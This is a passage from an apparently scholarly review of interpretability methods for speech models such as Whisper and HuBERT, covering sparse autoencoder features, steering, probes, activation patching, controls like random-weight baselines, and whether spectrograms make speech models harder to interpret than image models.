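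They report that more than half of the features recur when the autoencoder is trained from different starting weights. But in HuBERT the share varied by layer: 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. Most features in the early layers therefore depend on the starting weights. At most 3% of features matched between HuBERT and Whisper. The two models learned from different data and for different purposes, so the low overlap is not necessarily a fault of the autoencoders, but it means we can infer little about one speech model from a list of another's features.

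Some features were easy to name, such as those that marked laughter, sighs, sneezes, whispering, or the beginning and end of speech. To name features automatically, the researchers used one model to describe the sounds that activated each feature and a language model to summarise the descriptions. This worked for alarms and birdsong, but failed for a feature that responded to the syllable "ba", which the language model summarised as a man speaking.

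The researchers also labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present more than half the time the feature was active. On new recordings, the right phoneme was among the labels of the active features at 92% of time steps in Whisper's last encoder layer and 89% in HuBERT's. This scoring is generous because, if features for /s/, /z/ and /t/ are all active, the answer counts as correct whichever of the three was spoken.

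### Erasing a vowel

If each sound had its own feature, removing that feature would delete the sound. Aparin and colleagues tried this with recordings of five people reading out the letters of the alphabet. They removed features in order of how well each distinguished "A" from the other vowels. They had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to erase "A" almost completely. Recognition of the other vowels stayed fairly stable until they had removed more than 27%.

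According to the paper's abstract, erasing a concept requires removing 19–27% of the features. In the experiment, removing 19% is enough to erase "A", and at 27% the damage spreads to other vowels. The features do separate the vowels to some degree, since there is a range in which only "A" disappears. But a method meant to isolate concepts would ideally not leave information about one letter spread across hundreds of features. Aparin and colleagues note that in text models, removing a few dozen can be enough.

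Tests with other properties explain part of the difference. Between 10 and 150 features were enough to identify a speaker's sex or tell clean speech from noisy speech, while telling five accents or emotions apart took 500 to 3,000. Removing the information completely required suppressing about 2,000 features, because many features carry the same information. A small set of features that is enough for a classifier may therefore be only one of many such sets.

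### Fewer false speech detections, and a comparison with EEG

Whisper sometimes transcribes words when nobody is speaking. Aparin and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They trained a classifier to predict from the feature values when Whisper would mistake noise for speech, and picked the 100 features with the largest weights. They then shifted each of these features in the direction that made the error less likely:

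$$x_{\text{steered}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(f + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $s$ is 1 or −1 for the chosen features and 0 for the rest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

| | No steering | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections, MUSAN | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| False detections, FSD50K | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| False detections, WHAM | 51% | 14% | 3% |
| Word error rate, LibriSpeech | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

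Moderate steering reduced false detections by about 70% on average and made transcription only slightly worse. A baseline method reduced false detections less, to between 15% and 32%. Strong steering nearly eliminated them but made Whisper useless for real speech. The researchers chose the features using FSD50K, but results were similar on the other two collections, which suggests the features are not specific to one set of noises.

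These figures are based on Whisper's estimate of the probability that a recording contains no speech. A false detection means this estimate was below 50%, whether or not Whisper output any words. Counting the words it output for the same noises would show how much the steering helps a user.

The researchers also compared the features with EEG recordings of 19 people listening to audiobooks. For each feature, they fitted a model that predicts the signal $r$ at one electrode from the feature's recent values $s$:

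$$r(t) = \sum_\tau w(\tau)\,s(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

If the weight $w(\tau)$ differs reliably from zero, the brain signal tends to rise or fall $\tau$ milliseconds after the feature becomes active. Some features had such weights at delays of up to 500 ms, even after correcting for the number of tests. Many of these features respond to certain vowels, which are among the loudest parts of speech. Because EEG follows loudness, the correlation may be due more to volume than to the vowels themselves.

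### Probes in Whisper and an audio language model

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied several methods from language model research to Whisper-large-v3, which has 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers. They also studied Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model that pairs Whisper's unchanged encoder with a language model as its decoder, so the encoder results apply to both models.

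The researchers first trained probes on the activations of Qwen2-Audio's encoder. The best probes identified the speaker's sex with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25 and distinguished four English accents with 97.0% accuracy at layer 22. When the researchers asked Qwen2-Audio for the speaker's sex, it was right only 87.8% of the time, so its answers don't reflect all the information its encoder provides.

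Other probes distinguished between categories of spoken words, such as fruit and clothing. Accuracy increased with depth and averaged 85.6% in the last encoder layer. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder understands meaning. The probes may have relied partly on sound, since many country names, for example, end in "-ia". But sound is probably not the whole explanation, because information about it is available from the first layer on, and accuracy still increased with depth.

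The researchers trained a probe on the decoder's activations at the end of a transcript to recognise hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the recording. It was 93.4% accurate on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. But they defined hallucinations as the transcripts with the highest word error rates, and compared them only with perfect transcripts. A transcript can be badly garbled without being invented, and a monitor in everyday use would mostly have to classify transcripts between these extremes.

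They also used a probe to distinguish speech from noise in the decoder's activations, using noises that Whisper had transcribed as words. The probe was always right from layer 10 to layer 28. Whisper therefore has the information it would need to avoid these errors, unless the probe was picking up differences between the collections the speech and the noise came from.

### When the decoder settles on a word

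The logit lens shows how a prediction develops inside the decoder. Normally, only the last layer's activations $r$ are multiplied by a matrix $E$ to give each word or piece of a word a score. The logit lens does the same with the activations of every earlier layer $l$:

$$z^{(l)} = E\,r^{(l)}$$

In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the probability of the word the model eventually output was low until about layer 20, then rose steeply. From about layer 25, the other leading candidates also sounded more like the output word. Whisper's candidates were closer to it in sound than Qwen2-Audio's in every layer and, more surprisingly, closer in meaning in most layers.

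### Replacing activations to find the cause of an error

Probes and the logit lens only read activations. Activation patching changes them and observes what happens to the output. The researchers run the model on a recording, but replace the activations of one component with those from a reference recording, either fully or in part:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{reference}}$$

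If the output changes, that component influences it.

Glazer and colleagues used patching to study errors in which context overrides sound. They generated 700 spoken sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. They then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those for white noise. This restored the spoken word in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors. Patching the encoder corrected 130 errors, and patching the decoder corrected 126.

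The researchers conclude that the encoder encodes contextual expectations as well as processing sound. But these figures imply that at least 120 of the errors could be corrected in either the encoder or the decoder, so they do not show where the error starts. Also, because the competing words sound almost the same and there are so many components to try, a random disturbance may often be enough to change the output. Applying the same patches to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly would show how often they introduce errors.

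The results for repetition are much more specific. Whisper sometimes writes the same words over and over. The researchers collected 102 recordings that tend to cause this, and patched or switched off parts of each decoder layer. Changing the self-attention or feed-forward parts had no measurable effect. Changing the cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and in another 13% at layer 18. Each layer's cross-attention has 20 units called heads, and changing just one head in layer 18 stopped 78.1% of the repetitions. This is strong evidence that the loops depend on how the decoder reads the sound, although a transcript without a loop may still be wrong.

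### Transcribing from the middle of the encoder

Glazer and colleagues also skipped the upper encoder layers and passed a middle layer's activations to the decoder, a method they call the encoder lens. They tried it on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. With activations from layers up to about 22, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or only punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes began correctly and then made up a fluent continuation. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, it often repeated itself, and only the last two layers gave normal transcripts.

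Whisper's decoder was trained only on the output of the last encoder layer, so an earlier layer may contain information about the words even if the decoder produces an empty transcript from it. Qwen2-Audio has the same encoder, and its decoder produced accurate transcripts from any of the last five encoder layers, including those from which Whisper's decoder repeated text in loops. The words were therefore recoverable from these layers, and Whisper's decoder caused the loops.

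Given activations from earlier encoder layers, Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. The sentence probably comes from a collection of emotional speech in its training data. The encoder lens's output therefore depends heavily on the decoder's default text when it cannot decode its input.

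## What a match with human expectations proves

Unlike steering and patching, Krug's comparison of profiles only reads a network's activations, so its conclusion rests on an argument with two premises:

1. People can judge which groups of inputs are alike.
2. The network's activations for those groups show the same pattern of similarity.
3. Therefore, the network has learned meaningful concepts.

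Krug words the conclusion modestly. When activations agree with human expectations, "it indicates that the model learned meaningful concepts about the data". How strongly it indicates this depends on how often a match would occur without such concepts. If $M$ is a match and $C$ means that the network has learned the concepts, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid M)}{P(\text{not }C\mid M)} = \frac{P(M\mid C)}{P(M\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}$$

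Suppose we start out 50% confident that a network has the concepts, and a network with them would produce a match 90% of the time. A match then raises our confidence to 90% if a network without the concepts would produce one 10% of the time, but only to 53% if it would do so 80% of the time.

The word "learned" implies that training produced the similarity, and "concepts" suggests that the network uses that similarity to reach its output. A match with human expectations can occur when neither is true.

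### Similarity that is already in the spectrogram

A hidden layer can inherit similarities from its input. A small change in the spectrogram can only change W2L's activations by a limited amount, so for some constant $K$,

$$\lVert A(x)-A(y)\rVert \le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

where $A(x)$ stands for a layer's activations for the spectrogram $x$. If two sounds have almost the same spectrogram, they get almost the same activations, whatever the network has learned. The same applies to pictures. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Krug found similar activations for 4 and 9, and some overlap between 1 and 7. This fits how people see the digits, but the pixels overlap too.

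A hidden layer therefore has to match expectations better than the spectrogram does. Krug clustered both the spectrograms and the hidden layers, but compared them only by silhouette score, which does not show whether the plosives that clustered in W2L's layer 5 already clustered in the spectrograms.

Probe results in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) show how much a baseline can matter. A linear probe identified phonemes with 87% accuracy from HuBERT's last layer, but it reached 46% from the output of the convolutional layers, before the first transformer layer. For wav2vec 2.0, accuracy rose from 51% to 85% at layer 9 and fell to 74% in the last two layers. The convolutional layers are also trained, so measuring everything the models learned would require a baseline that uses the recordings themselves.

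The study applies the same reasoning to words, since a layer might seem to identify words only because it represents their phonemes. After the researchers removed phoneme information from the activations, a probe still identified words with a little over 90% accuracy in the best layers. Removing information about sequences of three phonemes lowered accuracy substantially in most layers, but results were mixed in the best ones.

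For similarities, one can use a measure from *Analyzing analytical methods*, the coefficient of partial determination:

$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_Z - e_{X+Z}}{e_Z}$$

Here $e_Z$ would be the squared error when we predict the phonetic similarity of two sounds from the similarity of their spectrograms alone, and $e_{X+Z}$ would be the error when we also use the similarity of their activations. If the error falls from 50 to 40, the result is 0.2, so the layer accounts for a fifth of what spectrogram similarity leaves unexplained.

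The most informative test would use sounds whose similarity to listeners differs from their similarity in the spectrogram. The /k/ in "key" has its burst at a higher frequency than the /k/ in "coo", yet English speakers treat them as the same sound. If W2L represented these two as more similar, relative to other pairs, than they are in the spectrogram, similarity inherited from the spectrogram could not explain the result.

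### Phonetic structure in untrained networks

A layer may match human expectations better than the spectrogram does because of the network's design rather than its training, since an untrained network also transforms its input. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi measured this effect in *Analyzing analytical methods* by comparing three trained speech models with copies that had random weights.

The first model was a transformer recogniser with a word error rate of 2.6% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. The second was trained to match photographs with spoken captions and was a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next. The third had nearly the same design, but it transcribed the captions, with a word error rate of 24.4%.

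The researchers applied probes and RSA to each model, first using activations from single time steps. The probe predicted the phoneme at that moment. For RSA, they correlated the cosine similarity between activations, across pairs of moments, with a value that was 1 if the two phonemes were the same and 0 if they differed.

They then averaged the activations over a whole recording. This time the probe had to say which phonemes occurred anywhere in it, and RSA compared the activations with the phoneme transcriptions, whose similarity was

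$$\text{sim}(a,b) = 1-\frac{\text{edits needed to turn } a \text{ into } b}{\text{length of the longer transcription}}$$

"Cat" and "bat", for example, differ by one edit in three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67.

| Method | Trained against random: transformer | Trained against random: recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, single moments | clear difference | small difference |
| RSA, single moments | little difference, low correlations | little difference, low correlations |
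| Probe, whole recordings | clear difference | clear difference |
| RSA, whole recordings | clear difference | clear difference |

Most scores for the random networks were well above zero, and some were close to the trained networks' scores. An analyst who probed single moments in the trained recurrent networks without comparing them to the random copies could easily have credited training with phoneme information that was largely present before training.

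Chrupała and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the networks combine information. A random recurrent layer mixes each moment's features with one another and with those of the moment before, which can make phonemes easier for a linear probe to separate. A random transformer mixes in the whole recording from the first layer on, so its activations are close to random and deeper layers add nothing.

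W2L's convolutions also combine only neighbouring moments, so an untrained W2L might well contain phonetic structure. Chrupała and colleagues point out that earlier studies of phonemes in speech networks, including Krug's 2018 paper, did not report this comparison.

Their results do not settle the question for profiles. Their test on single moments treats /s/ as equally different from /z/ and /aa/, whereas Krug asks whether /s/ is closer to /z/. Profiles also average over many excerpts, which removes much of the variation that weakens correlations between single moments. Settling the question would require clustering the profiles of an untrained W2L. The excerpts would have to be centred using TIMIT's labels, because an untrained network's saliencies would not reliably show where a phoneme is.

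If the untrained network also grouped the plosives, training would not be needed to explain the cluster, but the trained network could still be using it.

### Distinctions that the network does not use

A strongly active neuron has little influence on the next layer if its outgoing weights are small, as Krug notes when discussing how to relate the maps of different layers. Suppose a layer's first neuron outputs 10 for vowels and 0 for plosives, but its outgoing weights are zero. A second neuron outputs 1 for /aa/ and /t/ and 0 for /ae/ and /k/, and the later layers depend on it alone. The phonemes' activation profiles form separate clusters for vowels and plosives, but the later layers receive the same input for /aa/ and /t/.

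Krug's saliency mask partly addresses this problem, since it would remove the first neuron from the profiles. But a network's sensitivity to small changes may not predict what happens when it loses a distinction altogether. Ablation tests the effect of that loss directly by switching neurons off.

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* describes ablations in three small image classifiers, trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing. The researchers compared the effect of removing a neuron with its activity and its selectivity, which is

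$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the other classes. A neuron with averages of 0.2 and 0 has a selectivity of 1, while one with averages of 9 and 6 has a selectivity of only 0.2, despite being far more active.

In the clothing network, the neurons most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active, and the neurons whose removal did the most damage followed a different pattern from either. No single measure was enough to identify the important neurons. In the digit network, removing random neurons lowered accuracy most for sevens and least for threes, although a map of the input pictures separated both digits equally well. The researchers suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for sevens or stores threes more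 redundantly.

Ablation needs its own control, because removing any large set of neurons may damage a network. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) compares switching off class-specific neurons in a general audio model with switching off equal numbers of random ones. Switching off the class-specific neurons changed the accuracy for individual music genres, and improved it for country and pop, while switching off random ones had no effect. For emotions in speech, switching off random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

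*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) studies neurons that respond to a concept in both sound and text. To test whether losing these neurons harms a specific task, the researchers switched off increasing numbers of them, and did the same with five random sets of equal size. In ten of twelve cases, accuracy on the task associated with the neurons fell before accuracy on unrelated tasks, which is good evidence that the models use these neurons.

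It is harder to show that a network does not use something, because if two neurons carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. The redundancy among Aparin and colleagues' features suggests that overdetermination is common in speech models.

For W2L, one could remove from layer 5 the combination of activations that separates the plosive cluster from the other phonemes. If this caused more errors in the letters for plosives than in other letters, and more than removing a random combination would, W2L would be using the distinction.

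### Patterns found by searching

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found voxels in the fish that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

The researchers deliberately repeated the mistake on 300 film reviews, using the language model BERT with random weights. In each layer, they correlated the main directions of variation in the activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as expected after so many tests. Correcting for the number of tests removes such findings, but it doesn't help when an untrained network inherits real structure from its input.

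With cluster maps, the analyst can choose the layer, the threshold and the grouping. Krug clustered W2L's phoneme profiles in 12 layers and the spectrogram at four thresholds each, which makes 52 sets of clusters. If each had a 5% chance of showing a pleasing pattern by accident, and the sets were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring layers and thresholds give similar clusters. But Krug also chose which layers to inspect based on their scores, and named the clusters only after seeing them.

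W2L's plosive cluster is too specific for this to be a likely explanation. Six of the 60 phonemes on the map are English plosives, so the chance that four phonemes drawn at random are all plosives is

$$\binom{6}{4}\Big/\binom{60}{4} = \frac{15}{487{,}635} \approx \frac{1}{32{,}500}$$

Even among 400 random clusters of four, the chance of finding one made up only of plosives would be about 1 in 80, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the grouping could still come from the spectrogram, which would also put plosives together far more often than chance. The looser vowel clusters are harder to judge.

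An analyst can avoid such calculations by shuffling the phoneme names many times and scoring each shuffled map like the real one, including the search for the best layer and threshold. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles can give a value below 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That exemption justifies browsing cluster maps, but not concluding from them that a network has learned concepts.

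### When activations do not match expectations

Krug treats a mismatch as a reason for doubt. A mismatch would lower the probability of meaningful concepts from 50% to 10% in the first numerical example above, but only to 33% in the second.

Both figures assume that a network with the right concepts would produce a match 90% of the time, which is doubtful near the output of a letter recogniser. W2L has to write "pat" and "bat" differently, and its training error doesn't reward keeping "p" and "b" close together, so the large distance between them in the output layer isn't a sign of a fault.

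A mismatch in an earlier layer would be more worrying, though not conclusive. In the image classifiers studied in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, some classes that looked alike shared strongly active areas and others did not, with no obvious rule. To count a mismatch against a network, an analyst would need to say in advance which layer should show the similarity and why the task requires it.

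Krug also compares activations with human preferences. Someone who does not want an image network to distinguish people by skin colour may trust it more if its activations are similar across skin colours. But as Krug stressed about the face maps, different activations need not lead to discriminatory outputs. The later layers may ignore the difference, or need it to treat both groups equally well. A speech recogniser, for example, may have to detect a speaker's accent to transcribe the words correctly.

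Similar activations don't guarantee fairness either. If a neuron's activations for two groups of speakers differ by only 0.1, an outgoing weight of 100 turns this into a difference of 10 in the next layer. Comparing a recogniser's word error rates for speakers of two accents tests more directly whether it serves one group worse, because that depends on its outputs.

### Controls for a speech study

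| Control | Procedure for phoneme profiles | What could still explain a match |
|---|---|---|
| Input baseline | cluster the spectrograms, centred in the same way | the design of the network, without training |
| Random weights | repeat the analysis on several untrained copies | a grouping that the trained network does not use |
| Shuffled labels | assign excerpts to phonemes at random, keeping the group sizes | similarity inherited from the spectrogram |
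| Held-out speakers | choose the layer and threshold on some speakers, then test on others who were not in the training data | similarity inherited from the spectrogram |
| Intervention | remove the distinction, and separately a random part of the same size | damage to something else that the removed part encodes |

Shuffling the excerpts, unlike shuffling the names on a finished map, makes all the groups alike except for sampling error, so any group that still stands apart does so by chance.

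*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations. This is useful for testing claims about single neurons, but not claims about unmasked profiles, because a rotation doesn't change any Euclidean distances and therefore doesn't change the clusters.

Probes need a further check because a powerful probe may learn a distinction that the layer does not make explicit. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) describes phoneme probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons. The researchers also trained linear probes to control for this possibility.

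De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) combined several controls in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch, two each of wav2vec 2.0, the first version of HuBERT and the second version of HuBERT. The two models in each pair started from different random weights but produced very similar results.

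The baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of sounds other than speech. This is a more demanding comparison than a model with random weights, because the baseline has learned to process sound. For every model, the test recordings came from one male narrator, so differences between speakers could not create clusters.

They first applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in the activations that best separate labelled categories relative to the spread within each one. They then used silhouette scores to measure how well phones (individual speech sounds) were separated along those directions, on data they had not used to find them. A high score therefore shows that some part of the activations separates the phones. Unlike Krug's clusters, it does not show which phones have similar activations across the whole layer.

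The models trained on Dutch generally represented all nine kinds of structure better than the baseline, from acoustic features to syntax. Most of their scores passed the baseline's after about 10,000 training steps, but those for parts of speech took about 25,000 and those for sentence structure about 50,000. In layer 6 of the first version of HuBERT, these last two scores were still no better than the baseline's after 100,000 steps. Without the baseline, one could have mistaken these scores for evidence that the layer had learned grammar from speech.

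Using a single narrator removes one confound, but only a test on more speakers could show whether the same categories hold for other voices. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also describe their evidence as observational. They found that syntax emerges last in training, which may mean that a model has to distinguish words before it can learn how they combine. To test this, they propose suppressing the encoding of word forms during training and checking whether syntax still develops.

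## Is a speech model harder to interpret than an image model?

Krug compares activations because most other explanations of a network take the form of an input, and few people can read a spectrogram. *Beyond saliency* (2025), a paper on recognising emotions from speech, attributes the same difficulty to speech having no intuitive visual form, and Pastor and colleagues note that spectrograms are familiar to experts but hard for laypeople. Speech models therefore seem harder to interpret than image models.

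Whether a speech model is harder to interpret than an image model depends on what "interpret" means. It can mean interpreting the data, as when someone looks at a photograph and sees a dog. It can mean interpreting an explanation, as when someone looks at a heatmap of that photograph and judges whether the marked pixels make sense. It can also mean describing how the network's neurons work together, which is easier if each neuron responds to one kind of thing and each output depends on only a few neurons. Spectrograms make the data and the explanations harder to read, but the network itself could still be as simply organised as an image model.

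### An image network with scrambled pixels

Suppose we move every pixel of every photograph to a new position, using the same random rearrangement each time, so that the pictures look like static. We then rearrange the weights of the network's first layer in the same way. If $x$ is a photograph written as a list of pixel values, $W$ the first layer's weights and $P$ the rearrangement, then

$$(W P^{\mathsf T})(P x) = W x$$

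For example, a neuron with the weights [2, −1, 3] computes 10 − 1 + 0 = 9 from the pixels [5, 1, 0]. Moving the last number to the front of both lists gives the weights [3, 2, −1] and the pixels [0, 5, 1], and the result is still 9. (The first layer could no longer slide one small filter across the picture, but it could compute the same numbers with separate weights for every position.)

Every activation and output stays the same, although nobody could read the scrambled photographs or a heatmap laid over them. The profiles of the hidden layers stay the same too, so an analyst who knew which pictures showed cats and which showed lions could still compare their profiles. This is why Krug's method suits data that people cannot read. Unreadable spectrograms are therefore no evidence that a recogniser is internally complicated, though it might be, and we would have to look inside to find out.

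### Learning to read a spectrogram

The claim that people cannot read spectrograms is also too strong. *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (Lamel, 1988) traces the first attempts to read them to Bell Laboratories in 1943, where researchers hoped to develop a communication aid for deaf people. The prevailing opinion afterwards was that speech spectrograms were extremely difficult to read because neighbouring sounds change one another. For example, "did you" is often pronounced "didja".

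In 1978 and 1979, Victor Zue and Ron Cole tested how well Zue could label the phonemes in spectrograms of unfamiliar sentences. Zue had practised for at least 2,000 hours and could give up to three labels per segment. One of his labels matched at least one of three phoneticians' transcriptions for more than 85% of the segments. This scoring is generous, but the phoneticians agreed with one another only about 85% of the time. McLoughlin (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, credits Zue and Cole with showing that spectrograms could be used for speech recognition.

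Lamel lists the results of other experiments, which vary greatly with training and test conditions:

| Readers | Training | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 researchers, 1973 | professional experience | 19 sentences, seen through a 300 ms window | 33% |
| 1 researcher, 1979 | 30–40 hours | 49 sentences | 64% |
| 5 students, 1980 | 10 hours | 5 sentences | 51%, or 83% with up to three labels |
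| Zue, 1980 | at least 2,000 hours | 23 sentences | 85% with up to three labels |
| 8 people, 1984 | 22 hours | 50 whole words | 95% for the training words, 76% with new speakers |

After only ten hours of instruction, the students could name about half the segments on their first attempt. Reading was slow even for Zue, who needed about 12 seconds per segment at first and about 3 seconds with practice. An average segment in TIMIT is so short that 3 seconds is nearly 40 times its length.

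Most of these experiments tested few readers on few voices, so Lamel asked five readers to identify plosives spoken by 299 people. The readers saw only the plosive and the sounds next to it, so they could not guess it from the word. They were right 73–82% of the time, depending on the context, compared with 85–97% for people who listened. Random guessing among the six English plosives would be right about 17% of the time.

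People can learn to read spectrograms, and James and colleagues mention that some phonetics conferences hold competitions in it. Judging whether a recogniser relies on the right part of a spectrogram takes more than naming the sound, because the reader has to know which part identifies it. Lamel tried to write this knowledge down as rules, and found it much harder than expected because readers used more knowledge than they could put into words. When the finished rules were given descriptions of 94 plosives that people had identified correctly both by ear and from spectrograms, their first choice was correct for 88%.

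Photographs have the same problem. Most people can recognise a dog without being able to list the features they used, so they may also be poor judges of which pixels a network should use. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a paper on detecting artificial speech, points out that a heatmap shows where a model is sensitive but not which linguistic evidence it uses. A marked stretch of sound might matter because of its length or its pitch, just as a marked car door might matter because of its shape or its colour. People probably supply the missing reason more readily for the car door, so that heatmap feels clearer even though it is no more accurate. Heatmaps of speech recognisers are also often too diffuse to interpret at the level of words, according to *Listening with Attention* (2026), so even experts would have trouble with many of them.

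Spectrograms of everyday sounds are also hard to read. In *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers* (2024), three experts from audio or speech laboratories each sorted 80 spectrograms into ten categories, with labelled examples to refer to. Their combined answers were right 72.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.75%, a difference of one spectrogram. The experts had trouble telling dogs from sneezes, which few people would confuse by ear.

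Part of the difficulty is the format in which sound is displayed. *AudioViewer* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turned sounds into videos of changing faces or digits, because people are practised at telling such pictures apart. Participants distinguished words and speech sounds better in these videos than in spectrograms, and in a separate test nine people learned to identify a set of words with 87% success in as few as 16 attempts. The videos could help people notice that two sounds differ, but they would be little use for a heatmap, because the link between sounds and faces is arbitrary and a marked cheek would not correspond to any frequency.

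### Listening takes time and context

People can listen to a recording even if they can't interpret a plot of it. *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that audible explanations are more intuitive than visual ones for audio tasks, and a later version of the AudioMNIST paper by Becker and colleagues reports a user study that supports this. In *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024) found that users on average preferred L-MAC's listenable explanations to those of other methods.

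Sounds are harder to compare than images because people have to listen to them one after another. Twenty heatmaps fit on one page, and a viewer can look back and forth between them. Twenty clips of two seconds each form 190 pairs, and playing every pair once would take almost 13 minutes. The listener also has to remember the first clip while hearing the second.

Short fragments of speech are a further problem because sounds can be hard to identify out of context. Mermelstein and Rubin note in *Articulatory Synthesis* that vowels are harder to identify in isolation than within a syllable. Plosives depend even more on their surroundings, since the burst of a /t/ on its own is little more than a click. A vowel often consists of eight or more repeated cycles of the waveform, and O'Shaughnessy (2023) writes in *How Do Computers Understand Human Speech* that one cycle is enough to identify a phoneme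 in ideal conditions. One cycle lasts 10 ms in a voice with a pitch of 100 Hz.

An explanation could therefore mark exactly the right few milliseconds of audio and still be unrecognisable to a listener. Playing the neighbouring sounds too would make the /t/ recognisable, but the listener may then recognise it from sounds that the network did not use.

Measurements can partly replace looking and listening. *Beyond saliency* proposes measuring known acoustic cues to emotion within the regions a saliency map marks as most important. The reader then gets a description of those cues instead of having to read the spectrogram. This works where experts already know which cues to measure.

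### Which things are alike

Speech models are easier to interpret than image models in one respect. Comparing activations requires judging which groups of inputs are alike, and phonetics provides a way to do this that specialists broadly accept. It describes consonants by their voicing and by where and how the speaker makes them, so /t/ and /d/ differ only in voicing. Just 61 symbols are enough to label everything said in the TIMIT speech dataset.

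Natural photographs have no such agreed description. Krug gives the example of a network that classifies animals, and expects a cat and a lion to be more similar to each other than to an elephant. That fits their zoological families, but a lion is closer to an elephant in size, and photographs of the two often share a background of dry grass. WordNet, the database of word meanings behind ImageNet's categories, could supply the expected similarities, but it groups whales with other mammals, and a network that responded similarly to whales and sharks would not be obviously wrong.

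Phonetic categories also predict which sounds a classifier will confuse. *Boosting Local Spectro-Temporal Features for Speech Analysis* (2023) describes a classifier that correctly identified 59.5% of TIMIT's speech sounds from their spectrograms. Most of its errors were between sounds in the same phonetic category, and it mistook /t/ for /d/ more often than for any other sound. The paper attributes this to the two sounds having very similar spectrograms. Phonetic categories are a reliable guide to interpreting a speech model because they agree with similarities in its input. For the same reason, a hidden layer's activations may match those categories because of the spectrogram and not because of training.

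Phonetics describes how speech sounds differ, but it doesn't establish how much each difference should count. For example, /t/ differs from /d/ in voicing and from /k/ in place of articulation, but this doesn't determine which pair a network should represent as more similar. Phonetics also helps only with speech sounds. In the parts of Whisper that deal with words and their meanings, an analyst has no better guide to similarity than someone studying pictures of animals.

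### Labels and timing

Comparing activations takes more preparation than drawing a heatmap, because someone has to label the sounds. Trained phoneticians disagree on about 15% of segments, so some of a recogniser's apparent errors may only be disagreements with one phonetician. Lamel cites a 1975 experiment in which phoneticians transcribed unfamiliar languages less consistently than familiar ones. For a language without a corpus like TIMIT, an analyst may have to use phonemes derived from spelling.

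The analyst also needs to know when each sound occurs. Images need similar alignment, since Krug's test with shifted digits showed that average pictures blur in the same way when the objects are in different places. Natural photographs would be harder to line up than speech, because a phoneme varies in its length and its position along one axis, while a dog in a photograph can move in two directions, be near or far, and face any way.

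Finally, before seeing the activations, the analyst has to decide which groups should be similar and in which layer. This applies equally to photographs and speech, and the only difference is how much established knowledge the analyst can draw on.

### User studies

Researchers could compare explanations directly by showing the same people heatmaps of photographs and of spectrograms, then testing what they could predict about each network. Becker and colleagues and Paissan and colleagues compared different explanations of sound, so their studies cannot show whether people would have understood explanations of photographs better.

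*Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (2023), a review of research on recognising emotions from sound and pictures, concludes that the methods for pictures were more advanced and that research on audio was at an early stage. Only four of the papers it reviewed included user tests of their explanations. In 2026, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* still described audio as the less developed field. These are judgements about the available tools, and the gap may exist because more researchers have worked on images.

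Newer studies of speech do involve people, but they measure different things. *XSQ-AST* (2026) compared the saliency of a model that rates speech quality with the places where 40 listeners marked artefacts in synthetic speech. The model's most salient moment fell in the top half of the moments the listeners had highlighted in 70% and 73.3% of recordings for two methods based on the transformer's attention, and in 60% for a version of Grad-CAM. A random moment would fall there up to half the time. If there were 30 recordings, as the percentages suggest, random moments would score 60% or better almost one time in five.

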